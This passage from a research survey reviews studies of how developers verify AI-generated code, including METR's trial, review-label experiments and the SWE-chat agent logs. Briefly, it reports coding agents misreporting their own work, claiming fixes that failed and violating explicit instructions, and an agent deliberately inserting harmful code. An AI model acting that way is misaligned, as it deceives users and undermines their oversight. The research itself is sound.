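The trial by METR, in which Becker and colleagues collected the remarks about undocumented knowledge, used real work and stronger tools. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The tasks took about two hours each. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were near the frontier in early 2025.

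Randomising the tasks, and not the people, meant that each developer worked under both conditions. The researchers wanted to estimate

*S* = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

The estimate was *S* = 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19 percent longer when developers could use AI. The raw difference was 34 percent, but the estimate adjusts for the tasks with AI happening to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 percent.

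The trial also produced several measures of checking:

- The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the code changes that Cursor generated.
- In screen recordings of 44 tasks with AI, they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.
- In a survey, 75 percent said that they read every line of AI-generated code.
- In the same survey, 56 percent said that they often had to make major changes to it.

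Review time cannot account for the whole slowdown. If a task takes 1.19 times as long with AI and 9 percent of that time goes on reviewing and cleaning up, the task would still take about 8 percent longer without those activities (1.19 × 0.91 ≈ 1.08), assuming that the recorded tasks were typical. Developers also spent time on code they later rejected. One reported losing at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding all the changes and writing the solution by hand.

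METR's 9 percent and Mozannar and colleagues' earlier 22 percent measure different things, so the lower figure does not show a decline. METR counted visible on-screen activity during real tasks in familiar projects, while Mozannar and colleagues used short exercises and included time spent thinking about a suggestion. The developers in METR's study were also unusually demanding. Their projects have strict standards, and another person typically reviews each change. As far as Becker and colleagues could judge, the finished work was of similar quality with and without AI, but they did not plant errors or count the ones that developers missed.

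The slowdown applies to the tools of February to June 2025, and Becker and colleagues warned against assuming it would hold for later systems or unfamiliar code. They already had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a change to some of these projects without help, but typically left out documentation or important tests. A developer using such an agent would spend less time writing and waiting for small edits, but have a larger finished change to check.

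### Running values shown beside the code

To measure error detection, researchers need to know in advance which code is wrong. In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people, mostly students, a fixed set of five AI suggestions for each of two Python tasks. Eight used an editor that showed the program's values next to each line and updated them after every edit. The other nine had to run the code themselves and add print statements to see the values.

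One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie. All five suggestions were wrong. Three of the nine participants without the display submitted incorrect code without realising it, while all eight with the display detected the errors.

All three had accepted code that handled ties incorrectly. One never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example input and didn't notice that the input contained two equally common pairs, or that other suggestions gave different answers. One of them had also relied on an incorrect comment that the code resolved ties alphabetically.

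With so few people, this could easily be chance. Suppose that three of the 17 were going to miss the error whatever editor they used. The probability that all three would land in the group of nine is

(9 × 8 × 7) / (17 × 16 × 15) = 0.12

The probability that all three would land in the group of eight is 0.08, and these probabilities add up to the *p*-value of 0.206 that Ferdowsi and colleagues report.

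In the other task, on a table of data about dogs, two of the five suggestions were correct. Three participants ran out of time before they could tell which ones worked, and again all three lacked the display. One had added a print statement to every suggestion and then lost track of which ones looked promising. Ferdowsi and colleagues call this underreliance, because these participants did not use correct code that the assistant had suggested.

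One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight who had it. A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time. But this calculation combines two kinds of failure after the results were known, so it doesn't count as a finding, though it is a reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

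The participants with the display also spent less time reading the list of suggestions. In the dog task, they spent a median of 14 percent of their time on it, compared with 30 percent for the others, a statistically significant difference. They read less without detecting fewer errors. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, the display made effective checking easier, lowering *c* and probably raising *d*. In the invoice program, a similar display would have shown empty due dates for a series of recent invoices, and the developer might have wondered why.

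The experiment says less about false alarms, which occur when someone rejects correct code as wrong. Any display that makes people more suspicious could raise error detection and false alarms together. To tell these apart, a researcher also needs enough correct suggestions to calculate

false-alarm rate = correct pieces rejected / correct pieces shown

The letter-pair task had no correct suggestion for participants to reject. In the dog task, Ferdowsi and colleagues recorded failures that were unfinished judgments rather than wrong judgments.

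### Highlighting the code most likely to be wrong

Another way to make checking easier is to show people where to look. Helena Vasconcelos, who led the maze experiments, tested this with Bansal and other colleagues in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). They had 30 programmers correct code that Codex had written for three short exercises. The code for every exercise contained errors. In one, it converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. The programmers saw the code either without highlights or with one of two kinds of highlights.

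The first kind used generation probability. A language model writes code in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The editor highlighted the generated tokens with the lowest probabilities. The model already computes these probabilities when it generates code, and OpenAI's own testing page offered the same feature.

The second kind used the likelihood that a programmer would change the token. Vasconcelos and colleagues estimated this by having nine other people correct the code beforehand, with six working on each exercise. If three of the six changed a token, the estimate was 50 percent.

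Highlighting code by how likely it was to be edited helped programmers finish faster and make more targeted changes, and they also found it more useful. Highlighting based on generation probability gave no benefit over unhighlighted code on any of several measures.

Generation probability fails as a way to find errors because a token can have a low probability without being wrong. Many names would suit a new function equally well, so each has a low probability, and the editor highlights a perfectly good name. In one of the researchers' examples, the editor highlighted a function name, but the actual error was a "1" that should have been "-1". A model can also assign a high probability to a wrong token. A user who trusts these highlights will spend time on false alarms and may miss the error.

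The successful highlights relied on corrections that six people had already made to the same code, which an ordinary tool would not have. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training a more general version on records of programmers' edits, but this experiment did not test one. Every piece of code contained errors, so the experiment also can't show how often highlights would lead people to change correct code.

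Highlights can also only mark code that exists, and many of the security faults in Perry and colleagues' experiment were omissions. One encryption solution did not return an authentication tag, the value that lets a recipient detect tampering. The participant saw no sign that anything was missing and submitted the code. Running values might not have helped either, because the program encrypted text correctly.

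### Insecure answers and missing requirements

*From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which developers received ChatGPT responses manipulated to contain security faults. The developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as the use of MD5, an outdated method of protecting passwords, and did not check them properly. Prompts and guidelines about security reduced the use of insecure code. At least some of these developers could evidently act on security advice but had not thought to apply it until reminded.

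In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), most of the more than 100 developers did not notice harmful code that an agent had deliberately inserted, although code meant to deceive the reader is a different problem from an ordinary mistake.

Bappy and colleagues' study suggests why security faults reach the review stage. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 15 professional developers, interviewed them about security and then watched them program with Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the participants they observed stated a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. The interview should, if anything, have made them more likely to mention it.

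Developers who write code by hand can deal with such risks as they go. These participants mostly left them until they reviewed the agent's code, when they had less time and applied their knowledge less consistently. Their years of work before AI tools arrived did not reliably predict how well they did. The study had 15 participants and no group working without AI, so it cannot measure how many more faults this causes, but it does show that people can know about a risk and still not mention it.

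If the user leaves a requirement out of the prompt, the agent may not meet it, and the user then has to notice that something is missing from code that works. Some participants had found their own ways around this, either keeping prompt templates with security requirements or asking the agent after each task whether any security concerns remained. A context file could hold the same requirements permanently, but few of the files that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues analysed mentioned security.

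## Experiments comparing an assistant's code with a colleague's

A developer who misses an error in an assistant's code might have missed the same error in a colleague's. The security experiments don't test this, because they compared people who had an assistant with people who worked without one. Researchers have to vary the source of the code to find out whether it matters. In experiments that change only who reviewers think wrote the code, reviewers give supposed AI code at least as much attention as other code. But people writing programs with Copilot seem to question its suggestions less than a human partner's.

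### Human code with an AI label

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, asked 32 practitioners to review human-written code and led them to believe that an AI tool had written parts of it. The participants worked at 20 organisations in two European countries and averaged seven years' industry experience. Twenty were software developers, and the others included testers, data specialists and a security engineer. Each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file and no tests to run.

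The code came from pre-October 2021 versions of two popular open-source projects, written before tools like Copilot and ChatGPT were in general use. The researchers cut it down to standalone files and planted faults, such as a wrong variable or function call, along with examples of poor style. They told participants to imagine a company that let developers use a fictional internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, as long as they labelled its code.

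The label was a comment giving the tool's name, a date and time, and the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. The editor also highlighted the labelled passage. The seven passages included one of 2 lines and one of 25. Each participant saw labels in two of the four files, and the researchers rotated the files so that some participants reviewed each passage with its label and others reviewed it without. One passage was a function that converts Celsius to Kelvin but is described as converting to Fahrenheit. Its last line repeats a check that an earlier line has already settled.

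An eye tracker recorded fixations, in which the eye rests on one spot for more than 200 milliseconds, and saccades, the jumps between them. Khojah and colleagues used total fixation time to measure how long people examined a passage and saccade length to measure how thoroughly, reasoning that short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming.

People looked at labelled passages for longer. In the statistical model, the label had an effect of 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (95 percent credible interval 0.09 to 0.56). Since e^0.33 is about 1.39, this corresponds to roughly 39 percent more fixation time (interval 9 to 75 percent), before the model adjusts for the particular passage. On a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, the label added 5 seconds. On the 25-line passage, it added 15 seconds, or 60 percent. It made little difference on the shortest and simplest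 passages. Saccade length hardly changed (effect 0.01, interval −0.07 to 0.10).

Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on labelled code without reviewing it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on saccade length, the distance the eye jumps between fixations. Someone who reads a function twice at the same pace doubles the fixation time without changing the average saccade length. Two readings are surely more thorough than one, so the extra time is itself extra scrutiny. The researchers did not measure whether it helped anyone find the planted faults, and they had told participants that their performance would not be assessed.

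The extra time may have come from comparing the code with the prompt rather than from distrust of AI. In the interviews, 14 participants described using the prompt in their review. Five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as documentation, and two as both. Those who used it as a requirement looked back and forth between prompt and code. Unlabelled passages had neither a prompt nor highlighting, so the label gave reviewers something to compare the code with as well as a belief about its source. A label of the same size and colour that named a human author and described the request would have separated the two effects.

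Twenty of the 32 participants said they reviewed all the code in the same way. The other 12 looked for different problems in the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect poor style or inconsistency from it, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. One game developer would assume that a human had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but found the same complexity suspicious in an AI's work.

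### What eye movements can show

In eye-tracking data, a long fixation on a line of code may reflect careful thought, confusion or a wandering mind. The absence of any fixation is easier to interpret, because a reviewer whose eyes never rested on a line is unlikely to have found an error in it by reading. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work by Chandrika and colleagues in which people who looked at faulty code for longer also found more faults. Looking longer may have helped them, or they may have kept looking because they had already noticed something wrong.

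Attention can also change without a clear change in accuracy. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six patches, or small fixes, for JFreeChart, a Java charting library. Each patch came with a bug report that gave it high or low priority and attributed it to either a senior developer paid $100 an hour or a less experienced one paid $40. The researchers varied these details independently of the code. The students decided whether to accept each patch.

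| Label on the patch | Accepted | Correct judgments | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior author | 54% | 68% | 429 seconds |
| Junior author | 57% | 65% | 420 seconds |
| High priority | 56% | 70% | 449 seconds |
| Low priority | 50% | 63% | 406 seconds |

The author's experience made no significant difference to any of these measures, although students looked more at the relevant methods when the author was senior. Students spent 43 seconds longer on high-priority patches, a statistically significant difference. The 7-point difference in correct judgments was not significant, but with 222 reviews in total, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of that size. The students also rated the overall quality of high-priority patches higher, yet 68 percent said that urgency had not affected their decision to accept or reject.

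*An Eye for Trust* reports an experiment on the reputation of human authors and the urgency of a fix. The experiment had no Copilot condition, but two passages that don't fit the rest of the paper make it easy to mistake for a comparison between people and AI. One paragraph describes two bug-fixing tasks with help from a peer or from Copilot, and a figure caption claims that participants put more visual effort into checking outputs and errors with Copilot.

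### Disclosed AI use at Microsoft

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of label on a much larger group. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers randomly chose whether the author was listed as an engineer of the most junior grade or as a principal engineer, a much higher grade, and whether the accompanying message said that the author had used AI. Three of the pieces contained two to four planted bugs each.

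Disclosing AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of reviewers' comments. The estimated effect on ratings of the author's competence was −0.034 on a standardised scale (95 percent confidence interval −0.130 to 0.061). A senior title raised ratings of competence by 0.178 and ratings of the code by 0.148, although the code was identical. Butler and colleagues suggest that the students in *An Eye for Trust* showed no such bias because they had little experience of company hierarchies. The difference in sample size could also explain the differing results, since the Microsoft engineers produced 1,788 reviews.

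The engineers may simply have been used to AI, since 97.8 percent of them used it to write code. Butler and colleagues contrast this with a study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as less competent. The lower ratings came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI. In an earlier experiment by Huang and colleagues, from before language models, participants rejected more patches when the label attributed them to a machine.

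Some of the Microsoft reviewers may also have missed the disclosure. At least some noticed it, since they mentioned AI in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on code with the disclosure and in 7 of 236 on code without it, but the researchers did not check whether each participant had. The disclosure named a person who had used AI, so a colleague was still responsible for the code in every case. The ratings and comment counts don't show how many of the planted bugs the reviewers found.

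### People who knew that Copilot wrote the code

An older experiment, separate from the study of chat logs, did count repairs. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave three small Java projects to 28 people from a university community, mostly students. The researchers had chosen prompts that led Copilot to make mistakes, and the resulting code contained 12 errors, such as giving a lion feathers in a zoo program. Half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code. The other half were told nothing about its source, and 11 of those 14 did not realise that it came from an AI.

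The informed group fixed 57.7 percent of the errors (about 6.9 out of 12), and the uninformed group fixed 44.6 percent (about 5.4; *p* = 0.042). The informed group also reported more effort and had a longer total fixation time per task (254 seconds compared with 207). The extra attention that Khojah and colleagues observed may therefore have been useful, at least when people expected the errors that Copilot made at the time. Some of these errors were unlike a programmer's usual mistakes. In one task, Copilot had written the expected answer to an example directly into the program, which puzzled several participants.

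The result has other possible explanations. Participants could use Copilot to help with repairs, and the informed group did so nearly twice as often, although that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.093). Fixing an error also takes more than finding it, so a group could fix more errors without finding more. The uninformed participants did not see a colleague's name on the code, so the experiment compares knowing the source with not knowing it. It also used only one version of the code, which came from a tool much weaker than current ones.

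### Working with a partner or with Copilot

*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots* (Welter, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) studied people as they wrote code, whereas these reviewers and repairers received finished code. The study, from Sven Apel's research group at Saarland University, randomly assigned 19 students to work either in pairs without AI or alone with GitHub Copilot, which gave six pairs and seven individuals. They had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. At the time, Copilot used OpenAI's original Codex model and could only suggest completions; it had no chat window.

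Welter and colleagues judged scrutiny from what people said. The pairs talked to each other, and the individuals thought aloud. The researchers transcribed the recordings and divided the relevant speech into episodes, each beginning when someone needed or shared a piece of knowledge. One researcher labelled how each episode ended, and four others cross-checked a sample. An episode ended in "assimilation" if the person seemed to understand what they had received, for example by saying "I get it" or by rephrasing it. It ended in "trust" if they accepted it without fully understanding it, for example by saying "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

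The pairs had 210 episodes and the individuals had 126. Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as in the pairs, a statistically significant difference. The researchers also observed Copilot users accepting suggestions with little scrutiny in many sessions. About one in eight of the pairs' episodes ended because the pair got sidetracked, which almost never happened with Copilot.

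The method may exaggerate the difference in scrutiny. A partner can answer a question, and the person who asked will naturally say they understand, whereas Copilot gave no explanations. Someone thinking aloud alone may also check a suggestion without describing it. The statistical test treats the 336 episodes as independent, although they came from 13 sessions, so a few unusually trusting people could have produced much of the effect.

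Welter and colleagues did not report how many of the trusted suggestions were wrong, so the trust was not necessarily overreliance. Most Copilot users forgot to add the command that saves changes to the database, but in many cases Copilot suggested it. These participants were right to follow the suggestion, and they then realised that their other functions needed the command too.

An earlier eye-tracking study had similar results. In *How Readable is Model-generated Code?*, Al Madi (2022) had 21 students build a version of the game Minesweeper, spending 20 minutes with Copilot and 20 with a human partner. With the partner, they typed for half the time and watched for the other half. In the 15 usable recordings, students looked at each token for an average of 585 milliseconds with Copilot, which was 16 percent less than when typing beside a partner (696 milliseconds) and 12 percent less than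 when watching (664 milliseconds).

That difference could arise without carelessness, because people who spread the same attention over more code give less of it to each token. After adjustment for session length, the students produced an average of 19 lines with Copilot, compared with 11 when typing and 15 when watching. Al Madi, however, interprets the shorter times as a possible sign of automation bias, and also observed some participants accepting suggestions with almost no inspection.

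### Why the results differ

| Study | What differed | Task | Attention or acceptance | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khojah and colleagues | AI label or no label | Reviewing | More time with the label | Not measured |
| Butler and colleagues | AI use disclosed or denied | Reviewing | No clear change in ratings or number of comments | Not measured |
| Tang and colleagues | Told that Copilot wrote the code or not told | Repairing | More time when told | More fixed when told |
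| Welter and colleagues | Copilot or human partner | Writing | More acceptance without full understanding with Copilot | Not measured |
| Al Madi | Copilot or human partner | Writing | Less time per token with Copilot | Not measured |

The results differ between reviewing code and writing it. A reviewer's only task is to find problems, and the laboratory sets aside time for it. Someone writing a function wants to finish it and has to interrupt that work to examine a suggestion. In the earlier formula for when a check is worthwhile, the interruption raises the cost *c*, so a person could reasonably check less even with the same opinion of the assistant. Knowing the source can't by itself explain the difference, because everyone who used Copilot knew where its suggestions came from.

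The length of the code may contribute. Copilot's completions were often only a few lines long, and the label made little difference for very short passages in Khojah and colleagues' experiment. A one-line suggestion may look too simple to need checking, whoever wrote it.

Working with a human partner also changes more than the source of the code. Two people can see the code and either can object, the partner can explain a choice, and accepting it without thinking may feel awkward in front of them. The greater scrutiny in Welter and colleagues' pairs could therefore come from the partner's presence. People working alone on a colleague's written suggestions might have accepted them just as readily as Copilot's.

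Most of the people who wrote code in these experiments were students using early versions of Copilot, while the two recent review experiments used professionals. The two groups therefore differed in experience, tool quality and familiarity with AI as well as in task. A developer who reads a coding agent's diff has a finished change to review, as in the label experiments, but also a task of their own to complete. None of these five studies tested that combination.

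### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A better experiment would vary the source and the task separately. Participants would see the same suggestions, with the same errors, either while reviewing someone else's change or while building something themselves. Half of each group would believe the suggestions came from an AI, and half would believe they came from a colleague. For participants writing code, the researchers could send prepared suggestions through the same chat window, with the same delay and answers to questions, whether the supposed source was an AI or a colleague.

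The labels would have to match in size, colour and detail, and either both or neither should include the original request. The colleague's seniority should also stay the same, since Butler and colleagues found that a title alone can change how people rate code. The time limit, the available tests and the consequences of a mistake should stay the same too. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists further differences that can distort comparisons in ordinary work, including the risk of the change, the reviewer's familiarity with that part of the program, the contributor's history and the organisation's AI policy.

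Some of the suggestions must be correct, to reveal false alarms. Singh and colleagues used such a design with 385 developers, according to the table of earlier studies in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which gives designs but not findings. The developers saw either a human or an AI label on proposed revisions, some correct and some incorrect, at several levels of complexity. A standard measure of how well reviewers tell faulty code from correct code is

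*d*′ = *z*(share of faulty code rejected) − *z*(share of correct code rejected)

where *z* converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. (This *d*′ is unrelated to the *d* in the formula for checking.) Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers reject 55 percent of faulty code and 15 percent of correct code when they think a colleague wrote it. With an AI label, they reject 70 and 30 percent. They catch more errors with the AI label, but *d*′ falls slightly, from 1.16 to 1.05. The label has made them reject more code of both kinds, without making them any better at telling the two apart.

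## What users keep and correct in recorded agent sessions: SWE-chat

Records of ordinary work show how developers treat code they asked for themselves, but they contain no planted errors, so they can't replace an experiment like that. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected sessions with coding agents and matched them line by line with the code developers went on to commit. The Stanford team released the dataset in April 2026 and has kept adding to it. With data up to September, it holds almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 prompts from more than 700 public repositories. The 589 users contributed about 30 sessions each on average.

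The chat logs in *Programming by Chat* came from assistants inside code editors. SWE-chat mostly covers agents that developers run from the command line, and about 85 percent of the data in its first version came from Claude Code.

### Tracing lines from the agent to the commit

All the developers had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records work with coding agents. Once a developer switches it on for a repository, it creates a checkpoint whenever the developer or the agent commits code, according to Entire. A checkpoint includes the developer's prompts, the agent's transcript and a record of which lines came from the agent, according to Scarlett (2026) on Entire's website. The tool can label a commit with a summary such as "73% agent (146/200 lines)", an example from Entire's documentation.

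That label covers only the lines in the commit. To find out what happened to the rest of the agent's code, Baumann and colleagues started from the files as they were before the agent's work, replayed each of its edits in order, and tagged every line as old or written by the agent. They then compared the result with the files the developer committed.

Coding efficiency is the share of everything the agent wrote that reached the commit. The survival rate leaves out lines that the agent itself replaced, so it is the share of the agent's final version that the developer kept.

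Suppose an agent writes 100 lines to repair the invoice firm's date import, then replaces 20 of them after a failed test. It has written 120 lines in total, and its final version has 100. The developer deletes 22 of these, rewrites 6 and commits the other 72 unchanged:

coding efficiency = 72 / 120 = 60%

survival rate = 72 / 100 = 72%

If the developer also adds 12 new lines, the commit contains 90 lines (72 + 6 + 12), and the agent's share of it is 80 percent.

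Both measures compare whole lines, so renaming a variable that appears on ten lines reduces the count of surviving lines by ten, even though the program works as before. Entire also warns that line-by-line attribution becomes fragile when developers reorganise their commits or mix in their own edits. Baumann and colleagues therefore calculated these measures only for sessions whose lines they could match to commits unambiguously, 48.6 percent of sessions in the first version.

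### How much of the committed code the agent wrote

Baumann and colleagues sort sessions into three coding modes by the agent's share of the committed lines:

- **Vibe coding** (41.1 percent of sessions): the agent wrote at least 99 percent.
- **Collaborative coding** (33.9 percent): the agent wrote some of the code, but less than 99 percent.
- **Human-only coding** (25.0 percent): the agent wrote none of it.

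Agents still did work in the human-only sessions, such as explaining code, helping to find a bug or handling version control.

Over the roughly eight months of data, vibe coding grew from less than 20 percent of sessions in February 2026 to more than 50 percent in the most recent months, so the overall figure of 41.1 percent understates its current share. The same developers may have handed more of their work to agents over time, or newcomers may have worked this way from the start. The mix of projects certainly changed, since a large part of the early data came from Entire's own repository. Following only developers who were active throughout would help separate the two explanations.

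### How much agent-written code developers keep

Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4 percent reached a commit. The share was 65.0 percent in vibe coding and 55.9 percent in collaborative sessions. The paper's first version had quite different figures, which still circulate. For example, the listing for *SWE-chat* at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a survival rate of 44 percent for agent-produced code.

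| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | Almost 6,000 | Almost 18,000 |
| Vibe coding | 40.8% | 41.1% |
| Collaborative coding | 36.5% | 33.9% |
| Human-only coding | 22.7% | 25.0% |
| Agent-written code that reached commits | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| The same, in vibe coding | 59.0% | 65.0% |
| The same, in collaborative coding | 38.2% | 55.9% |

Baumann and colleagues caution that the higher share in vibe coding could mean that the agent's code suited the task better or that users examined it less. A developer who reads every line and finds nothing to change leaves the same record as one who commits the code unread.

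The definition of vibe coding also contributes a little to the gap. If an agent writes 100 lines and the developer rewrites two of them, the agent's share falls to 98 percent and the session counts as collaborative. Vibe-coded sessions therefore contain hardly any rewritten lines. The effect on the gap can only be small, because in the first version users deleted 42.2 percent of agent-written code and rewrote only about 4 percent. Deleting lines doesn't move a session out of the vibe coding category, as long as the developer adds almost nothing.

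Developers sometimes delete an agent's code for reasons other than its quality. For example, an agent may write a temporary script to reproduce a bug. Baumann and colleagues also point out that a developer may rewrite the agent's idea in a different file, where line matching can't find it. So the 59.4 percent figure doesn't measure developers' approval, and some of the code in the other 40.6 percent was useful.

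Vibe coding also used roughly three times as many tokens per committed line as collaborative coding. Baumann and colleagues suggest that human guidance helps agents produce code with fewer tokens. However, part of the difference may come from code the developers wrote themselves, because the measure divides tokens by all committed lines. If an agent uses the same number of tokens to write the same 50 lines in two sessions, and the developer adds another 50 by hand in one of them, that session will show half as many tokens per committed line.

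### Corrections, rejections and failure reports

The logs contain more direct evidence of scrutiny in what users wrote after the agent finished a turn, meaning its work on a single prompt. In Claude Code sessions, users pushed back in 45.7 percent of turns. Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback, each with an example from the logs:

- **Correction:** the user redirects the agent or tells it something it has missed. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field available in an API.
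- **Rejection:** the user refuses or undoes the work. One reverted changes that the agent had already committed and asked for a completely different approach.
- **Failure report:** the user says that the result doesn't work. One agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

The labelling instructions count a change of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as a correction, so we can't read the 45.7 percent as an error rate. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, did the labelling. Its labels matched people's on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, and on the exact category in 67. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, but the researchers chose the cheaper model because each label required processing the whole session up to that point.

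A stricter definition gives a much lower rate. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an early release of SWE-chat. Several of the researchers had also worked on *Programming by Chat*. They used GPT-5.4 to find breakdowns between developer and agent, each supported by quotations in which the developer objected. A second pass discarded the 46 percent of candidates that the conversation did not support. In command-line sessions, about 5 breakdowns remained per 100 user turns, roughly a ninth of the pushback rate in SWE-chat. The two samples overlap only partly, and one breakdown can provoke several objections, but much of the difference probably comes from how much each team required before counting a problem.

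Tang and colleagues also looked at what the objections were about. In 49.5 percent of the command-line breakdowns, the agent had violated an explicit instruction, for example by asking for confirmation after the developer had told it not to. In 26.7 percent it had misreported its own work, and in 24.3 percent it had misread what the developer wanted. Only 8.5 percent involved faulty code. (A breakdown could have more than one label.)

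These proportions partly reflect which problems are easy to notice. Developers know what they told the agent to do, so they can recognise a violation without studying the code, whereas finding a fault in the code may take careful reading or testing. Tang and colleagues also expect the logs to omit more of the small coding errors, because developers can fix those in the editor without mentioning them.

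### Interruptions, and how rarely agents ask

Users can also stop an agent while it is working, which they did in 4.5 percent of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat. In one session, a user asked the agent to change a project's README file, but it began running installation commands instead. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why people interrupt Claude Code, using 500,000 interruptions that Claude had classified. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to provide missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because the user had enough help to continue alone. Many users evidently supply context only after seeing the agent go wrong without it.

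Users with about 10 sessions behind them interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. Experienced users were also more likely to let Claude act without asking for approval first. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in oversight from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but people who stay with a tool for hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

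Agents rarely ask for the missing information. In the current version of SWE-chat, they stopped to ask a question in 6.8 percent of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7 percent when the user wanted code explained or tested. The first version reported 1.4 percent across all Claude Code turns. These figures are consistent with the clarification tests, in which GPT-5.5 missed most of the points it should have raised.

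Baumann and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that the share of agent stops was much lower in their data than in Anthropic's. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The gap may be partly due to different definitions of a stop. Anthropic reports that 35 percent of Claude's stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and only 13 percent were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. A low rate of stops is a problem only to the extent that agents guessed wrong when they could have asked, and neither dataset shows how often a question would have been useful.

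### Errors that nobody mentioned

Users push back often, which shows that they notice many problems, including in vibe coding. In the first version, they pushed back at about the same rate in every coding mode. But the logs can't be used to measure what share of errors users catch, because they contain at most the errors that someone found and mentioned.

A user who correctly points out 40 errors in 100 turns has found 80 percent of them if the agent made 50 errors, but 40 percent if it made 100, and the log could contain the same messages in either case. A fall in pushback would also be ambiguous, because it could result from better code or less attentive users.

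Pushback may also depend on what a user can see. The first version grouped prompts into 20 topics. Users pushed back most often on frontend work, the part of a program that appears on the screen, doing so in 75 percent of cases. Agents may be worse at this work, or users may have strong opinions about appearance. But a misplaced button is obvious to anyone who opens the page, while a fault like the one in `import.py` can go unnoticed for months. The user who sent a screenshot of a broken feature had checked what the program did, and may never have looked at the code.

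For a similar reason, Tang and colleagues' figures can't be used to measure how often agents correct themselves. Among the breakdowns that were visibly resolved, the agent resolved 91.5 percent after the developer objected and only 3 percent on its own. But the study defined a breakdown as something a developer objected to or corrected, which mostly excluded mistakes that an agent quietly repaired. The conversation also showed a resolution for only 9.3 percent of breakdowns, since developers tend to report failures and move on without comment when something works.

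### Security findings in committed code

To look for problems that users had missed, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep on the code before and after each commit. Semgrep is a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it and reports passages that match known risky patterns. The researchers counted a vulnerability as introduced if Semgrep reported it after the commit but not before, in a file that the commit had changed. For each coding mode, they then calculated

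rate = 1,000 × (introduced findings) / (lines added)

Vibe-coded commits introduced about 3.8 times as many findings per line as human-only commits. In one example, an agent wrote Python code that inserted a user-supplied value into a command and passed the result to the system shell. Someone who controlled that value could add a command to delete files. The standard fix is to pass the command and the value separately, so that the shell never interprets the value. Both versions behave the same on harmless input, so running the program with such input would not reveal the flaw.

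The first version put the ratio at about nine, so the estimate has proved unstable. One likely reason is that vibe-coded commits made up a small part of the code examined. In that version, the rates per 1,000 lines were 0.76 for vibe coding, 0.14 for collaborative and 0.08 for human-only commits, with an overall rate of 0.11. If *w* is the vibe-coded share of all added lines, and every other line had the lowest rate, then

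0.08 × (1 − *w*) + 0.76 × *w* = 0.11

which gives *w* ≈ 0.04. Any collaborative code in the mix makes the share smaller still, although rounding in the published rates could push it up to about 6 percent. The current version's overall rate, 0.13, also implies a share of only a few percent. A limited number of projects could therefore have a large effect on the vibe coding rate. The other commits may also include long machine-generated files, which would lower their rates without anyone having written safer code.

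Baumann and colleagues conclude that agent-written code introduces more vulnerabilities. However, the developers in their study chose how to work, so there are several other possible explanations for this result. The security experiments by Perry and colleagues and by Sandoval and colleagues randomly assigned who had an assistant.

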